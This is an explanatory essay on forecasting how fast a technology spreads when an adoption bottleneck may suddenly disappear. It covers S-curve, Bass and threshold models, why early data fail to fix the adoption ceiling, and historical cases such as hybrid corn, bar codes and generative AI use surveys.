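# Forecasting How Fast a Technology Spreads When an Adoption Bottleneck May Suddenly Disappear

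## What an adoption forecast predicts, and what a bottleneck is

An adoption forecast estimates how many people or organisations will use a technology by some future date, or how much they will use it. Governments need such estimates to plan power grids, training and regulation, and companies need them to decide what to build. Most forecasters start by plotting past use, fitting a line or an S-curve (a path that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off) and extending it.

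Extrapolating from past use is unreliable in one common situation, where a technology works but few people use it well, seemingly because of a single obstacle. For example, electric cars run well but drivers have nowhere to charge them, or a medical device does well in trials but the regulator has not approved it. Past use then depends on the obstacle as well as on the technology. The slow trend may be a fair guide to the next five years if the obstacle lasts that long, but it may be close to useless if the obstacle disappears next year.

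### Invention, adoption, depth of use and effect

A forecaster has to say what is spreading before asking how fast it will spread. Invention is the development of a new capability. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Depth of use is how much of their work adopters do with the technology. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, costs or jobs. The definitions of invention, adoption and diffusion follow the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the large effects of AI will take decades to arrive. They add a stage between invention and adoption called innovation, which turns a method into a product that people can use.

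A hypothetical insurance office shows how these can change at different times. Its clerks settle 1,000 claims a week. In January a software company releases a model that reads handwritten claim forms far better than any earlier one. This is an invention, but it changes nothing at the office, which hasn't bought it. In March the office buys a licence for every clerk. A survey would now count it as an adopter, although the clerks open the program only about once a month. Over the summer they get used to it, and by September they draft half of all decisions with it. Depth has risen from almost nothing to a half, with the same licences and the same model. The office still settles 1,000 claims a week, however, because two senior adjusters must sign every decision and can only get through 1,000. In November the manager lets clerks sign off small claims themselves, and output rises to 1,400 a week,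 although the software, the number of users and the share of machine-drafted decisions haven't changed since September.

Real figures show similar gaps between use and effect. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) for work in the past week. It assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% of them, by the workers' own estimate. The gap looks wider in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. While 69% of the firms used AI, the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

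Depth can also grow while adoption stands still. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of its business customers. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers and would not show up in a count of adopters. Volume of text is a rough measure of depth and doesn't directly measure effect.

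The phrase "adoption rate" is ambiguous. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys from the end of 2025 and found that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used language models, and 78% worked at firms that used AI of some kind. Much of the difference between these figures comes from firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but 56% of employment, and they use AI the most. A forecast that "adoption will reach 50% by 2028" would thus predict a large increase if it referred to the share of firms, but the share of the labour force at firms using language models had already passed 50% by the end of 2025.

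A usable forecast specifies a measure and a date. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives one based on a US Census Bureau survey. Around the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and the firms' own plans implied that 22% would within six months. This forecast is easy to check but narrow, because the paper finds that workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that firms can adopt it without their workers using it. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter in the 2026 report of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes more generally that little can be inferred about economic impact from a 50% adoption rate if most of the adopting firms barely use the technology.

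Each stage needs its own evidence. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), products with trials of whether they help people at real work, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A forecaster who goes straight from a benchmark score to national productivity is predicting the three later stages without showing evidence for any of them.

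### What separates a bottleneck from other causes of slowness

An adoption bottleneck is a missing condition that holds back use even if everything else improves. A bottleneck can limit a technology's effect in the same way. In the insurance office, the two adjusters' signatures limited output, so a better model or more licences would not have increased it.

Economists call this kind of bottleneck a binding constraint. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) develops the idea for slow-growing economies, but its reasoning also applies to technology adoption. It assigns each obstacle two numbers: τ, the size of the distortion, such as the height of a tax, and λ, the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. An obstacle can have a large τ and a tiny λ. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing if firms have few projects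 they want to invest in. The binding constraint is the obstacle with the largest λ, which may not be the one that looks biggest or draws the most complaints. The full gain also includes the effect of the change on every other distortion, which can add to the direct gain, reduce it or even outweigh it. Hausmann and colleagues consider most of these interactions nearly impossible to work out in advance. A technology forecaster therefore has reason to be cautious even after identifying the right obstacle, because removing it may increase use less than its prominence suggests.

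For technologies, the missing condition often lies outside the product. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, distinguish a technology's performance "as-developed" from its performance "as-used". An electric car's performance as developed depends on its battery and design, but its performance as used falls short if there are too few charging stations. They tested the idea on ten new generations of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits on chips, introduced between 1972 and 2009. Every generation performed better than the last, and customers knew about it and wanted it. Yet some generations took over quickly, some slowly, and some never did. The state of the surrounding equipment and the room left for improving the old machines together explained much of the difference. Ten cases from one industry is a small sample, but the buyers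 were experts, so ignorance or conservatism is unlikely to explain why some generations spread slowly or failed.

A friction, unlike a bottleneck, slows everyone a little, and reducing it speeds everyone up a little. Learning is one example. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which is consistent with learning taking time and effort. Removing a bottleneck can produce a break, which is a lasting change in the speed of adoption or in its ceiling (the share of potential users at which adoption levels off). Better training probably wouldn't produce one, because it would shorten the learning period worker by worker.

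Slow uptake may also mean that the product is not yet good enough, or not yet worth its price, for most potential buyers. American farmers took half a century to switch from horses to tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, found that a simple growth model reproduces the pace between 1910 and 1960 without any of the obstacles that many people have blamed for the delay. Tractors kept getting better during those years, and horses, which needed more labour, stayed competitive until wages rose. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, points to the narrow range of jobs that early tractors could do. On either account, many farmers who waited were right to wait, and no single missing piece would have put a tractor on every farm if it had arrived in 1920. The tractor's slow early adoption curve could still have looked like that of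 a technology held back by a bottleneck, because the two cases differ in people's reasons for not buying, which the curve doesn't show.

### Five kinds of bottleneck

Technical bottlenecks are failures of a component, a complement or a single property such as reliability. The first commercial bar codes, in the 1960s, went on the sides of railway freight cars so that trackside scanners could identify each car as it passed. According to Brown's *A History of the Bar Code*, nobody had allowed for the cars' bouncing, and the scanners misread them. This case is close to that of a product that is simply not good enough, but it counts as a bottleneck to the extent that one identifiable fault, rather than a general shortfall, blocked adoption.

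Economic bottlenecks are costs that leave a working technology too expensive for most of its uses. In 2001, Brown named the price of silicon chips as the main obstacle to putting radio tags on ordinary goods. A five-cent chip was close, and Brown expected that chips costing under one cent would turn even cereal boxes into radio transmitters.

Organisational bottlenecks are inside the adopting firm. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned the factory's layout and working practices around the production line.

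A coordination bottleneck arises when each party's gain from adopting depends on others adopting too. Manufacturers gained little from putting bar codes on groceries unless shops had scanners, and shops gained little from scanners unless goods carried codes. In 1976, two years after the first product was scanned, 4,412 American manufacturers had registered for codes and shops had 78 scanner installations. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) takes these figures from an industry newsletter. Basker and Simcoe also find that manufacturers became more likely to register when others selling through the same retail channels did so. Real cases often mix types of bottleneck, and cost was also an obstacle here, since an early system for a large supermarket cost around $300,000 in 1982 dollars.

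Legal bottlenecks are rules that forbid a use or make it too risky. A medical device may need a regulator's approval before doctors can use it, however good it is. Rules about data may hold back software less visibly. The St. Louis Fed column found that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at work, although measures of how well AI suits their tasks predict 61%. It connects such gaps with sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. That is plausible, but the survey did not test what caused the gap.

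The type of bottleneck matters to a forecaster because it affects how suddenly the bottleneck can disappear. A law can change on a fixed date. Coordination problems can end almost as abruptly. In 1886, American railways converted 13,000 miles of track to a standard gauge over one weekend. Factories, however, had to change their layouts one by one, so that bottleneck disappeared more gradually.

### Two opposite errors

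Forecasters can assume a bottleneck will last when it is about to disappear, or predict its end too early. They made both errors about the grocery bar code within a few years. Studies for the industry's committee projected savings of more than $40 million by the mid-1970s, which required shops and manufacturers to adopt the code quickly and together. They didn't, and the savings did not arrive on time. Commentators then made the opposite error, and Business Week declared the technology a failure in "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed". Scanner adoption began to accelerate around 1981, and by 1999 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers put the grocery industry's savings at $17 billion a year. That estimate may be too high, since it appeared in an anniversary study and Brown, who repeats it, worked for the body that administers the code. But it would have to be several hundred times too high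 for the savings to fall short of the original $40 million projection.

The early numbers alone would hardly have produced a better forecast. Thirty stores were scanning in mid-1975, and there were 78 installations a year later. Adding 48 a year gives about 460 by 1984, while multiplying by 2.6 a year gives more than 160,000, which exceeds the number of grocery stores in the country. The actual figure was around 10,000, or about 8% of stores. Two points are very little data, and fitting curves to early data is difficult in many other cases too, but a forecaster in 1976 would have learned more by asking what the stores were waiting for.

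People often predict the end of an occupation too soon because they jump between the stages described above. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He was drawing a conclusion about jobs from a forecast about invention. Narayanan notes that radiology is still projected to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to depend on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. Even if Hinton had been right about deep learning, his advice would not have followed, because something other than the ability to read scans was keeping radiologists employed.

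For AI as a whole, both errors could do serious harm. If the share of American work hours assisted by AI keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach about an eighth by mid-2031, and schools, employers and lawmakers can adjust as they go. A sudden break from that trend would leave them much less time. Executives already expect more change than they have seen. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted a 0.7% cut in employment at their firms over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% rise. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same research, reports that nine in ten firms had seen no effect on jobs so far, but only roughly 60% expected none over the next three years. Regulators who plan for slow diffusion may act too late, and those who plan for a sudden break may burden useful products with rules against a danger that never comes. Narayanan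 and Kapoor expect gradual change and warn against drastic intervention. Others think advanced AI could remove its own adoption bottlenecks. If so, much of the preparation would have to happen before the adoption figures showed any need for it.

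## S-curve models and why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Most numerical forecasts of adoption use one of a few equations that produce an S-curve. The equations are based on different explanations of why adoption takes time, so they imply different outcomes if an obstacle suddenly disappeared. For all of them, the first years of data contain very little information about the ceiling.

### The logistic curve and hybrid corn

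The most common S-curve is the logistic. Economists took it up after Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used it to describe the spread of a new kind of seed across the United States. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded about 15 to 20% more per acre than the older seed. For each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts, Griliches fitted the equation

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

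where P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. Because a is hard to interpret, Griliches reported a start date in its place, the year in which hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling.

The equation implies a simple rule for growth at any moment:

growth per year = b × P × (1 − P/K)

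Growth is slow at first because P is small, fastest when P is half the ceiling, and slow again at the end because P is close to K. Adoption climbs from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years if b = 1, and in eight years if b = 0.5.

| State | Start date | Speed (b) | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
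| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% |

Griliches explained all three numbers largely by profit. Start dates depended on the seed companies, which entered the densest corn markets first. Speed depended on what farmers stood to gain. Since hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, the gain per acre was largest where yields were already high, and the gain per farm was largest where farms grew a lot of corn. These two variables accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states and about 70% of the variation in ceilings. On poor land at the edge of the corn-growing region, many farmers had no market for extra corn, so better seed was not worth its price.

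Rural sociologists objected that education, social contacts and local habits mattered too. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) conceded that the data could hardly separate the two explanations, because poor corn and poor people tended to occur in the same places. A chart in the article also shows that almost no Iowa farmers planted only hybrid corn the first time they tried it. The percentage of acreage therefore reflects both how many farmers used hybrids and how much of their corn was hybrid.

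The logistic equation leaves out the bottleneck that delayed hybrid corn. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and good ones for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s. In Griliches's method, this delay affects only the start date, and the curve describes adoption after suitable seed went on sale. That was reasonable for a retrospective study in the 1950s, but a forecaster in 1940 would have needed to know when the breeders would succeed, and could not have found that date by fitting a curve to Georgia's near-zero adoption.

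The speed b can also combine the effects of several causes. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, point out that Griliches left out the weather and the changing price of seed. Hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary seed in the late 1930s but only about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. The economic historian Richard Sutch, whose work they discuss, argues that the drought of 1936 sped up the switch because farmers could see hybrids surviving in dry fields. Griliches had tried to explain year-to-year changes by prices and yields, but the trend was so strong that it left those variables nothing to explain. In his later *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) was "not entirely happy" with a curve driven only by the passage of time. When a smooth trend combines several causes, the forecaster has no way of knowing which of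 them must continue for the trend to continue.

### Models of imitation and substitution

Griliches gave no theoretical reason why the curve should be logistic, or why farmers did not all switch at once. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) credits the economist Edwin Mansfield with supplying a reason in 1961. Mansfield studied industrial equipment such as continuous rolling mills, and assumed that firms delay because they lack information and that they get it from firms that have already adopted.

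The argument resembles a model of an epidemic. Let P be the share of firms that have adopted, and suppose firms meet at random. The chance that a meeting pairs an adopter with a non-adopter is proportional to P × (1 − P). If the non-adopter decides to adopt after a fixed fraction of these meetings, P grows at a rate that is also proportional to P × (1 − P), which is the logistic rule with a ceiling of 100%. Mansfield then proposed that this fraction is larger for more profitable innovations, so they spread faster.

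A pure imitation model cannot start by itself, because with no adopters there is nobody to imitate. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this in 1969 by adding a second influence:

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the number who ever will, so m − N is the number still to come. The first bracket is the hazard rate, which is the chance that a remaining buyer adopts in the next period. The innovation coefficient p represents outside influences such as advertising, and the imitation coefficient q represents the influence of existing users. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.4, the hazard rate is 1% per year at launch and 21% once half the market has adopted. Sales peak after about nine years and then fall as the market fills up. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with speed q.

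John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric published a third version in 1971, for cases in which a new technology replaces an old one. They tracked the new technology's share of the combined market, f, and assumed that the ratio f/(1 − f) grows by a constant percentage each year. If the ratio doubles annually, a share of 10% becomes 18% after one year, 31% after two and 47% after three. This too is a logistic curve, but its ceiling is fixed at 100% because Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution that has gained a few per cent of the market will run to completion. Only the speed and the date are left to estimate. The method works if the replacement is complete, but it would have failed badly in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where Griliches reported in 1960 that hybrid corn had settled at roughly 30 to 60% of acreage.

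### The threshold model

David's threshold model explains slow adoption without assuming that anyone is unaware of the technology. Each potential user adopts as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost, and adoption is gradual because this happens at different times for different users.

David developed the idea to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper among farmers in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper saved harvest labour on every acre, but it cost the same for a small farm as for a large one. The break-even acreage was therefore the annual cost of the machine divided by the saving per acre. Farmers with more acres of wheat than this bought a reaper, and those with less did not. As the machine improved and its cost fell relative to harvest wages, the break-even acreage fell and smaller farms began buying reapers too.

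If z* is the break-even acreage and F(z*) is the share of farms below it, adoption is 1 − F(z*). David shows that this can produce exactly the same logistic curve as imitation. Suppose half the farms in a county grow more than 30 acres of wheat, and the ratio of farms above any size z to farms below it is (30/z)². With a break-even size of 300 acres, the ratio is 1 to 100, so about 1% of farms adopt. If the break-even size then falls by 22% every year, the ratio rises by 65% every year, and adoption follows a logistic curve with b = 0.5. A forecaster who saw only the adoption figures could not tell whether farmers were copying their neighbours or waiting for the machine to pay.

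The difference matters when something changes suddenly. Suppose the break-even size has fallen to 60 acres, so 20% of farms have reapers, and a new design then halves the machine's cost. The break-even size drops to 30 acres, and adoption rises to 50% as fast as the factory can deliver. In Mansfield's model, a better product speeds up adoption, but the rise is still gradual because non-adopters have to hear about the product from adopters. Doubling b from 0.5 to 1 at the same point would lift growth from 8 to 16 percentage points a year.

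The size of the jump depends on how many users are just short of the threshold. If the cost had halved when the break-even size was still 300 acres, adoption in the invented county would have risen only from 1% to 4%. David notes that if all users were identical, they would all choose the same date. A forecaster therefore needs to know the circumstances of people who have not adopted, and past adoption figures cover only the part of the distribution that the threshold has already crossed.

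Hybrid corn can be treated the same way. Sutch, quoted by Meyers and Rhode, calculates that hybrid seed cost $6 a bushel during the Depression and that a bushel planted two acres. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel, so a farmer needed about 9 extra bushels per acre to cover the $3 of seed, but field tests in Iowa showed a gain of 4 to 6. On these figures, farmers who kept their old seed were right not to switch, and they needed cheaper or better seed more than they needed information. Meyers and Rhode add that seed companies sometimes let farmers plant half a field with hybrids and pay with the difference in yield, which would have lowered the threshold for switching below what the list price implies.

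Expected price changes also affect adoption, because a firm that buys a machine today gives up the chance to buy it for less next year. In a version of the model that David developed with Trond Olsen, the firm should buy only when the yearly benefit covers the interest on the price plus the expected fall in the price that year. For a $1,000 machine at 5% interest, the benefit must be at least $50 a year if the price is stable, but $250 if buyers expect it to drop by $200. News that a bottleneck is about to disappear can therefore reduce adoption in the meantime, and growth may look weakest just before it speeds up.

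The reaper's history does not fit David's model neatly. *Beyond the Threshold*, a 1995 article based on new records of early buyers, found that a surprisingly large number of them had small farms. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services had emerged, so a farmer did not need to grow enough wheat to keep a machine busy. This is evidence against calculating the threshold farm by farm. It is still compatible with the broader idea that people adopt a technology when it is profitable, but a forecaster would have had to foresee a new way of sharing machines as well as their price.

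### Where each model puts a bottleneck

| Model | Why adoption takes time | Ceiling | Effect of a sudden improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | No reason given | Fixed, chosen to fit the data | None, unless the forecaster changes b or K |
| Mansfield | Non-users have to learn from users | Fixed, all potential users | Faster spread, no jump |
| Bass | Outside influence, then imitation | Fixed, estimated from past sales | Faster spread if p or q rises, no jump |
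| Fisher–Pry | Gradual replacement of the old technology | Fixed at 100% | None, unless the forecaster changes the speed |
| Threshold | The technology does not yet pay for everyone | Everyone for whom benefit exceeds cost | Immediate jump, limited by supply |

Except for the threshold model, these models absorb the effect of a bottleneck into their constants. For example, if only drivers with a garage can charge an electric car, sales will slow as fewer of those drivers are left to buy one, and the fitted K will settle near their share of the population. The equation has no term for access to charging, so a forecaster cannot tell from it that public chargers would raise K. If poor charging instead discourages every driver a little, the fitted b will be low, and the forecaster will treat that low value as a fixed property of electric cars, although it is partly due to the charging network.

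The threshold model can represent an obstacle explicitly, but only if the forecaster can express it as a cost or a benefit to each user. Its simplest form does not cover coordination bottlenecks, such as the one that slowed the grocery bar code. To include them, the forecaster has to make each user's benefit rise with the number of other users. Adoption can then stay low for years and later speed up as each new user raises the benefit to others.

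Combining regions can also hide a bottleneck. When areas start at different times, their combined curve is flatter than a typical area's curve. In Griliches's figures, the speed for Illinois as a whole was 0.79, while seven of its nine districts had speeds of 0.91 or more. The flattening was greater for the whole country, where Iowa started in 1936 and Georgia in 1948. Slow national growth can therefore be a series of fast local transitions, each starting when an area gets the missing piece. If all the remaining areas got it in the same year, national adoption would speed up sharply, even if their farmers behaved just as farmers in earlier areas had.

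### Why early data mislead

Two hypothetical technologies both start with 1% of potential users and follow logistic curves exactly. One has a ceiling of 100% and a speed of 0.5 a year. The other has a ceiling of 30% and a speed of 0.55 a year.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, speed 0.5 | Ceiling 30%, speed 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
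| 4 | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 25.1% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 26.8% |

Through year five, the two technologies' adoption shares differ by less than half a percentage point, and for the first four years the one with the low ceiling is slightly ahead. By year ten, the one with the high ceiling has more than twice as many users as the other. Better statistics would not help much, because a random survey of 1,000 firms measures a share of 11% with a standard error of about one point, more than twice the gap in year five.

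Curves with different ceilings look alike early on because percentage growth is b × (1 − P/K), which is close to b for any ceiling K while P is small compared with K. The ceiling affects percentage growth only by slowing it, and a slightly higher speed b can offset the early part of that slowdown. The forecaster therefore has to estimate both b and K from one observed growth rate.

The Bass model has the same problem. Multiplying out its equation gives

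new adopters = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

With a market of one million people, p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the model predicts about 17,640 new buyers a year once 20,000 people have bought. If the market is instead 500,000 and p is 0.02, the model predicts 17,280. This 2% difference is well within the ordinary noise of sales data, even though one market is twice the size of the other.

Real products have diverged just as widely after similar starts. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, collected American data on 18 products. Clothes dryers and videotape recorders both took about 19 years from launch to reach 10% of households. Dryers then took another 11 years to reach 30% and seven more to reach 50%, while recorders took three years and then two. A forecaster with annual figures might have noticed recorders speeding up during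 those first 19 years, but the time each product took to reach 10% did not predict how quickly it would spread afterwards. Woo and Magee did not use logistic curves to compare speeds, partly because the fits are unreliable without data on most of the process.

### How large the fitting errors are

Small measurement errors can change the estimated ceiling a lot. Suppose the curve with the 100% ceiling is the true one, and a forecaster has measurements for years one, three and five. The first two are exact, but the survey in year five gives 10% instead of the true 11%. The only logistic curve through these three points has a ceiling of about 32%. If the survey had given 12%, no logistic curve would have passed through all three points, because percentage growth would have risen between the measurements, and on a logistic curve it can only fall. More data points would reduce this problem but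 not remove it. In practice, a forecaster is likely to accept a 32% ceiling as sensible but try to correct a fit with no ceiling, which may be one reason why fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low.

In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with varying noise and lengths of history. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's full range, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. For a technology with a true ceiling of 60%, a forecaster would have to wait until adoption reached 30%, and the estimated ceiling would then probably fall between 48% and 72%. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because a forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot tell whether adoption has passed half of it. It also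 describes favourable conditions, since the simulated data came from S-curves with fixed ceilings.

With real products, the estimated ceiling is often too low. *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van Den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examined three regularities in studies that fit the Bass model or similar ones with an unknown ceiling. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data. The estimated imitation coefficient tends to fall as later years are added, and it tends to be lower where the estimated ceiling is higher. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the model can match the growth so far only with very strong imitation in a small market. As growth continues, refitting the model gives a higher ceiling and weaker imitation. A forecaster who refits it every year may therefore conclude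 each time that the market is nearly full.

Early estimates of the ceiling can also be too high, so always raising them would not correct the bias. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, used simulations and 12 real data sets to show that the direction of the bias depends on the shape of the true curve. If adoption is more skewed to the right than the Bass model allows, with a longer tail of late adopters, the estimated ceiling starts too high and falls as data accumulate. With less skew, it starts too low and rises. Early on, the forecaster has not seen the tail and so cannot tell which correction to make.

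S-curves also do poorly against simpler methods in the cases where forecasts would be most useful. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared them with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values without assuming a ceiling. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging ones the S-curves' percentage errors were about a hundred times larger than usual. The data were counts of research papers, which need not behave like adoption, but the paper's explanation for the failures applies to both. Early on there is too little data to fit the curve, and by the time there is enough, most of the growth has already happened.

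Averaging several forecasts is a common remedy for unreliable models. In their review *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) recommend combining methods different enough that their errors are not highly correlated. Logistic, Bass and Fisher–Pry forecasts would not meet that condition very well, because all three would depend on the same few early observations, which do not determine the ceiling.

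### Letting the price or the ceiling change

Researchers have long known that a fixed speed and a fixed ceiling are simplifications. In 1957 Griliches knew of only one attempt to deal with a moving ceiling, a study of car demand published by General Motors in 1939 that included a "variable maximum ownership level". His own ceilings soon needed revising. His 1957 fits put Louisiana at 53% and Mississippi at 60%, but in 1960 he expected the South as a whole to level off at about 70 to 80%. He wrote that the ceiling would change with better hybrids, better markets for corn and large changes in acreage.

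Bass and two co-authors added price and advertising to the Bass model in 1994, as *Improved Bass Model Using Sales Proportional Average* (Abu Sleem, Alromema and Abdel-Aal, 2024) recounts. Their version multiplies the hazard rate by a factor that depends on how fast the price is changing. If each 1% fall in price raises the hazard rate by 2%, a price that falls by 10% every year keeps the hazard rate 20% higher than it would be at a constant price. Because that increase is the same every year, a model that ignores prices can fit the data equally well with a higher p and q. This helps explain why the original model often fits well without prices. It also means that a good fit to a period of steady price cuts is no evidence that prices don't matter.

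If the price instead halves in a single year, the factor doubles the hazard rate for that year and then returns to normal. People who would have bought later buy sooner, but m does not change. The extended model can therefore represent a sudden rush of buyers, but not a price cut that brings in people who would otherwise never have bought.

To represent the removal of a bottleneck, a model needs a ceiling that can move. Woo and Magee describe a "stock adjustment" model, which economists have applied to computers, in which technical improvement enlarges the potential market and adoption then climbs towards the new limit. Farm tractors are a good candidate for this model. Gross found that they spread rapidly within the few jobs they could do, then stalled until manufacturers switched to general-purpose models. The early wave, in the 1920s, was concentrated in wheat-growing states such as Kansas,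 and a second followed in the 1930s in corn-growing states such as Iowa. A curve fitted to the wheat states in 1930 might have described those states well but missed most of the remaining market.

A moving ceiling can have a very large effect. Take the invented technology with the 30% ceiling, which stands at 26.8% in year ten after gaining about two points in the previous year. Suppose a change in the law then opens the rest of the market and lifts the ceiling to 100%, with the speed still at 0.55. Adoption gains 12 points in the following year and reaches 85% by year fifteen, compared with just under 30% without the new law. Both futures have the same history up to year ten, so no method of fitting a curve to that history could distinguish them.

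Other models let the coefficients drift over time. *Parameter variation and new product diffusion*, a 1998 paper, compares fixed, flexible and randomly varying coefficients on data for two consumer durables. These models can follow a break more quickly than a fixed curve, but only once new observations contradict the old speed. In the example above, a drifting model would start to raise its forecast in year eleven, when adoption was already at 39%.

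To forecast a break, the forecaster has to supply at least three inputs that past adoption data do not contain: the date the obstacle disappears, the new ceiling, and the speed of the climb towards it. Given these inputs, an extended model can calculate the consequences and show which input matters most. In the example, delaying the new law by three years would leave adoption in year fifteen at about 55% instead of 85%. The date has to come from evidence about the obstacle itself, such as the progress of a bill, the price of a component or, for hybrid corn, the results of the breeders' field trials.

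## How one missing piece holds back adoption

A forecaster who knows when an obstacle will disappear still has to estimate how much use will rise afterwards. The increase depends on how the missing piece interacts with everything else the technology needs. Economists have mostly studied this interaction in production, where several steps have to work before anything useful comes out.

### When a job needs every step

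The simplest case is production in fixed proportions. A hypothetical bottling plant fills, caps and labels every bottle. Its machines can fill 100 bottles a minute, cap 60 and label 90, and its output is the smallest of these numbers:

output = min(100, 60, 90) = 60

Suppose a capping machine limits a bottling plant to 60 bottles a minute. A faster filling machine would not raise output. A new capping machine that handles 200 bottles a minute would raise output at once, but only to 90, a 50% gain, because labelling would then set the limit. To predict the size of the jump, a forecaster needs to know the next constraint as well as the current one.

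In many jobs, the steps follow one another, so their times add up. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps, and a new tool does nine of them ten times faster. Those nine now take 54 minutes together, but the tenth still takes an hour, so the whole job is only 5.3 times faster. If the tenth step also becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes ten times faster.

| Steps that are ten times faster | Hours for the whole job | Speed compared with the start |
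|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Each improvement saves the same 54 minutes, but the first makes the job 10% faster and the last makes it 90% faster, because so little other work is left by then. A firm with a fixed number of jobs to do sees no jump, since each improvement saves it the same amount of labour. But a firm that can sell as many jobs as it finishes nearly doubles its output with the last improvement.

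Firms can also drop a slow step if they don't need it. In *We Won't be Missed*, a theoretical chapter about an economy in which computers can do all work, Restrepo (2025) makes a similar distinction for whole economies. Work is a "bottleneck" if unlimited growth in output requires the amount of that work, or its marginal value, to grow without limit too. Work is "accessory" if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests energy production and logistics as possible bottlenecks, and fine dining and the arts as possible accessories, but notes that the real division depends on future preferences and technology. A step that takes a long time today may therefore limit future growth very little.

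### When every step must go right

Steps can also depend on each other through quality. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, turned this into a production function:

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

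Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α sets how much extra capital helps, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after a task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a flaw that always lowers its value by 5%.

Because the success rates of the steps multiply, a small failure rate at each step can produce a large one for the whole job. A 20-step job succeeds only 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 82% at 99% per step and 98% at 99.9%. If a firm will use a technology only when at least 80% of jobs succeed, it won't adopt it until each step succeeds about 98.9% of the time, so steady technical progress can lead to a sudden decision to adopt.

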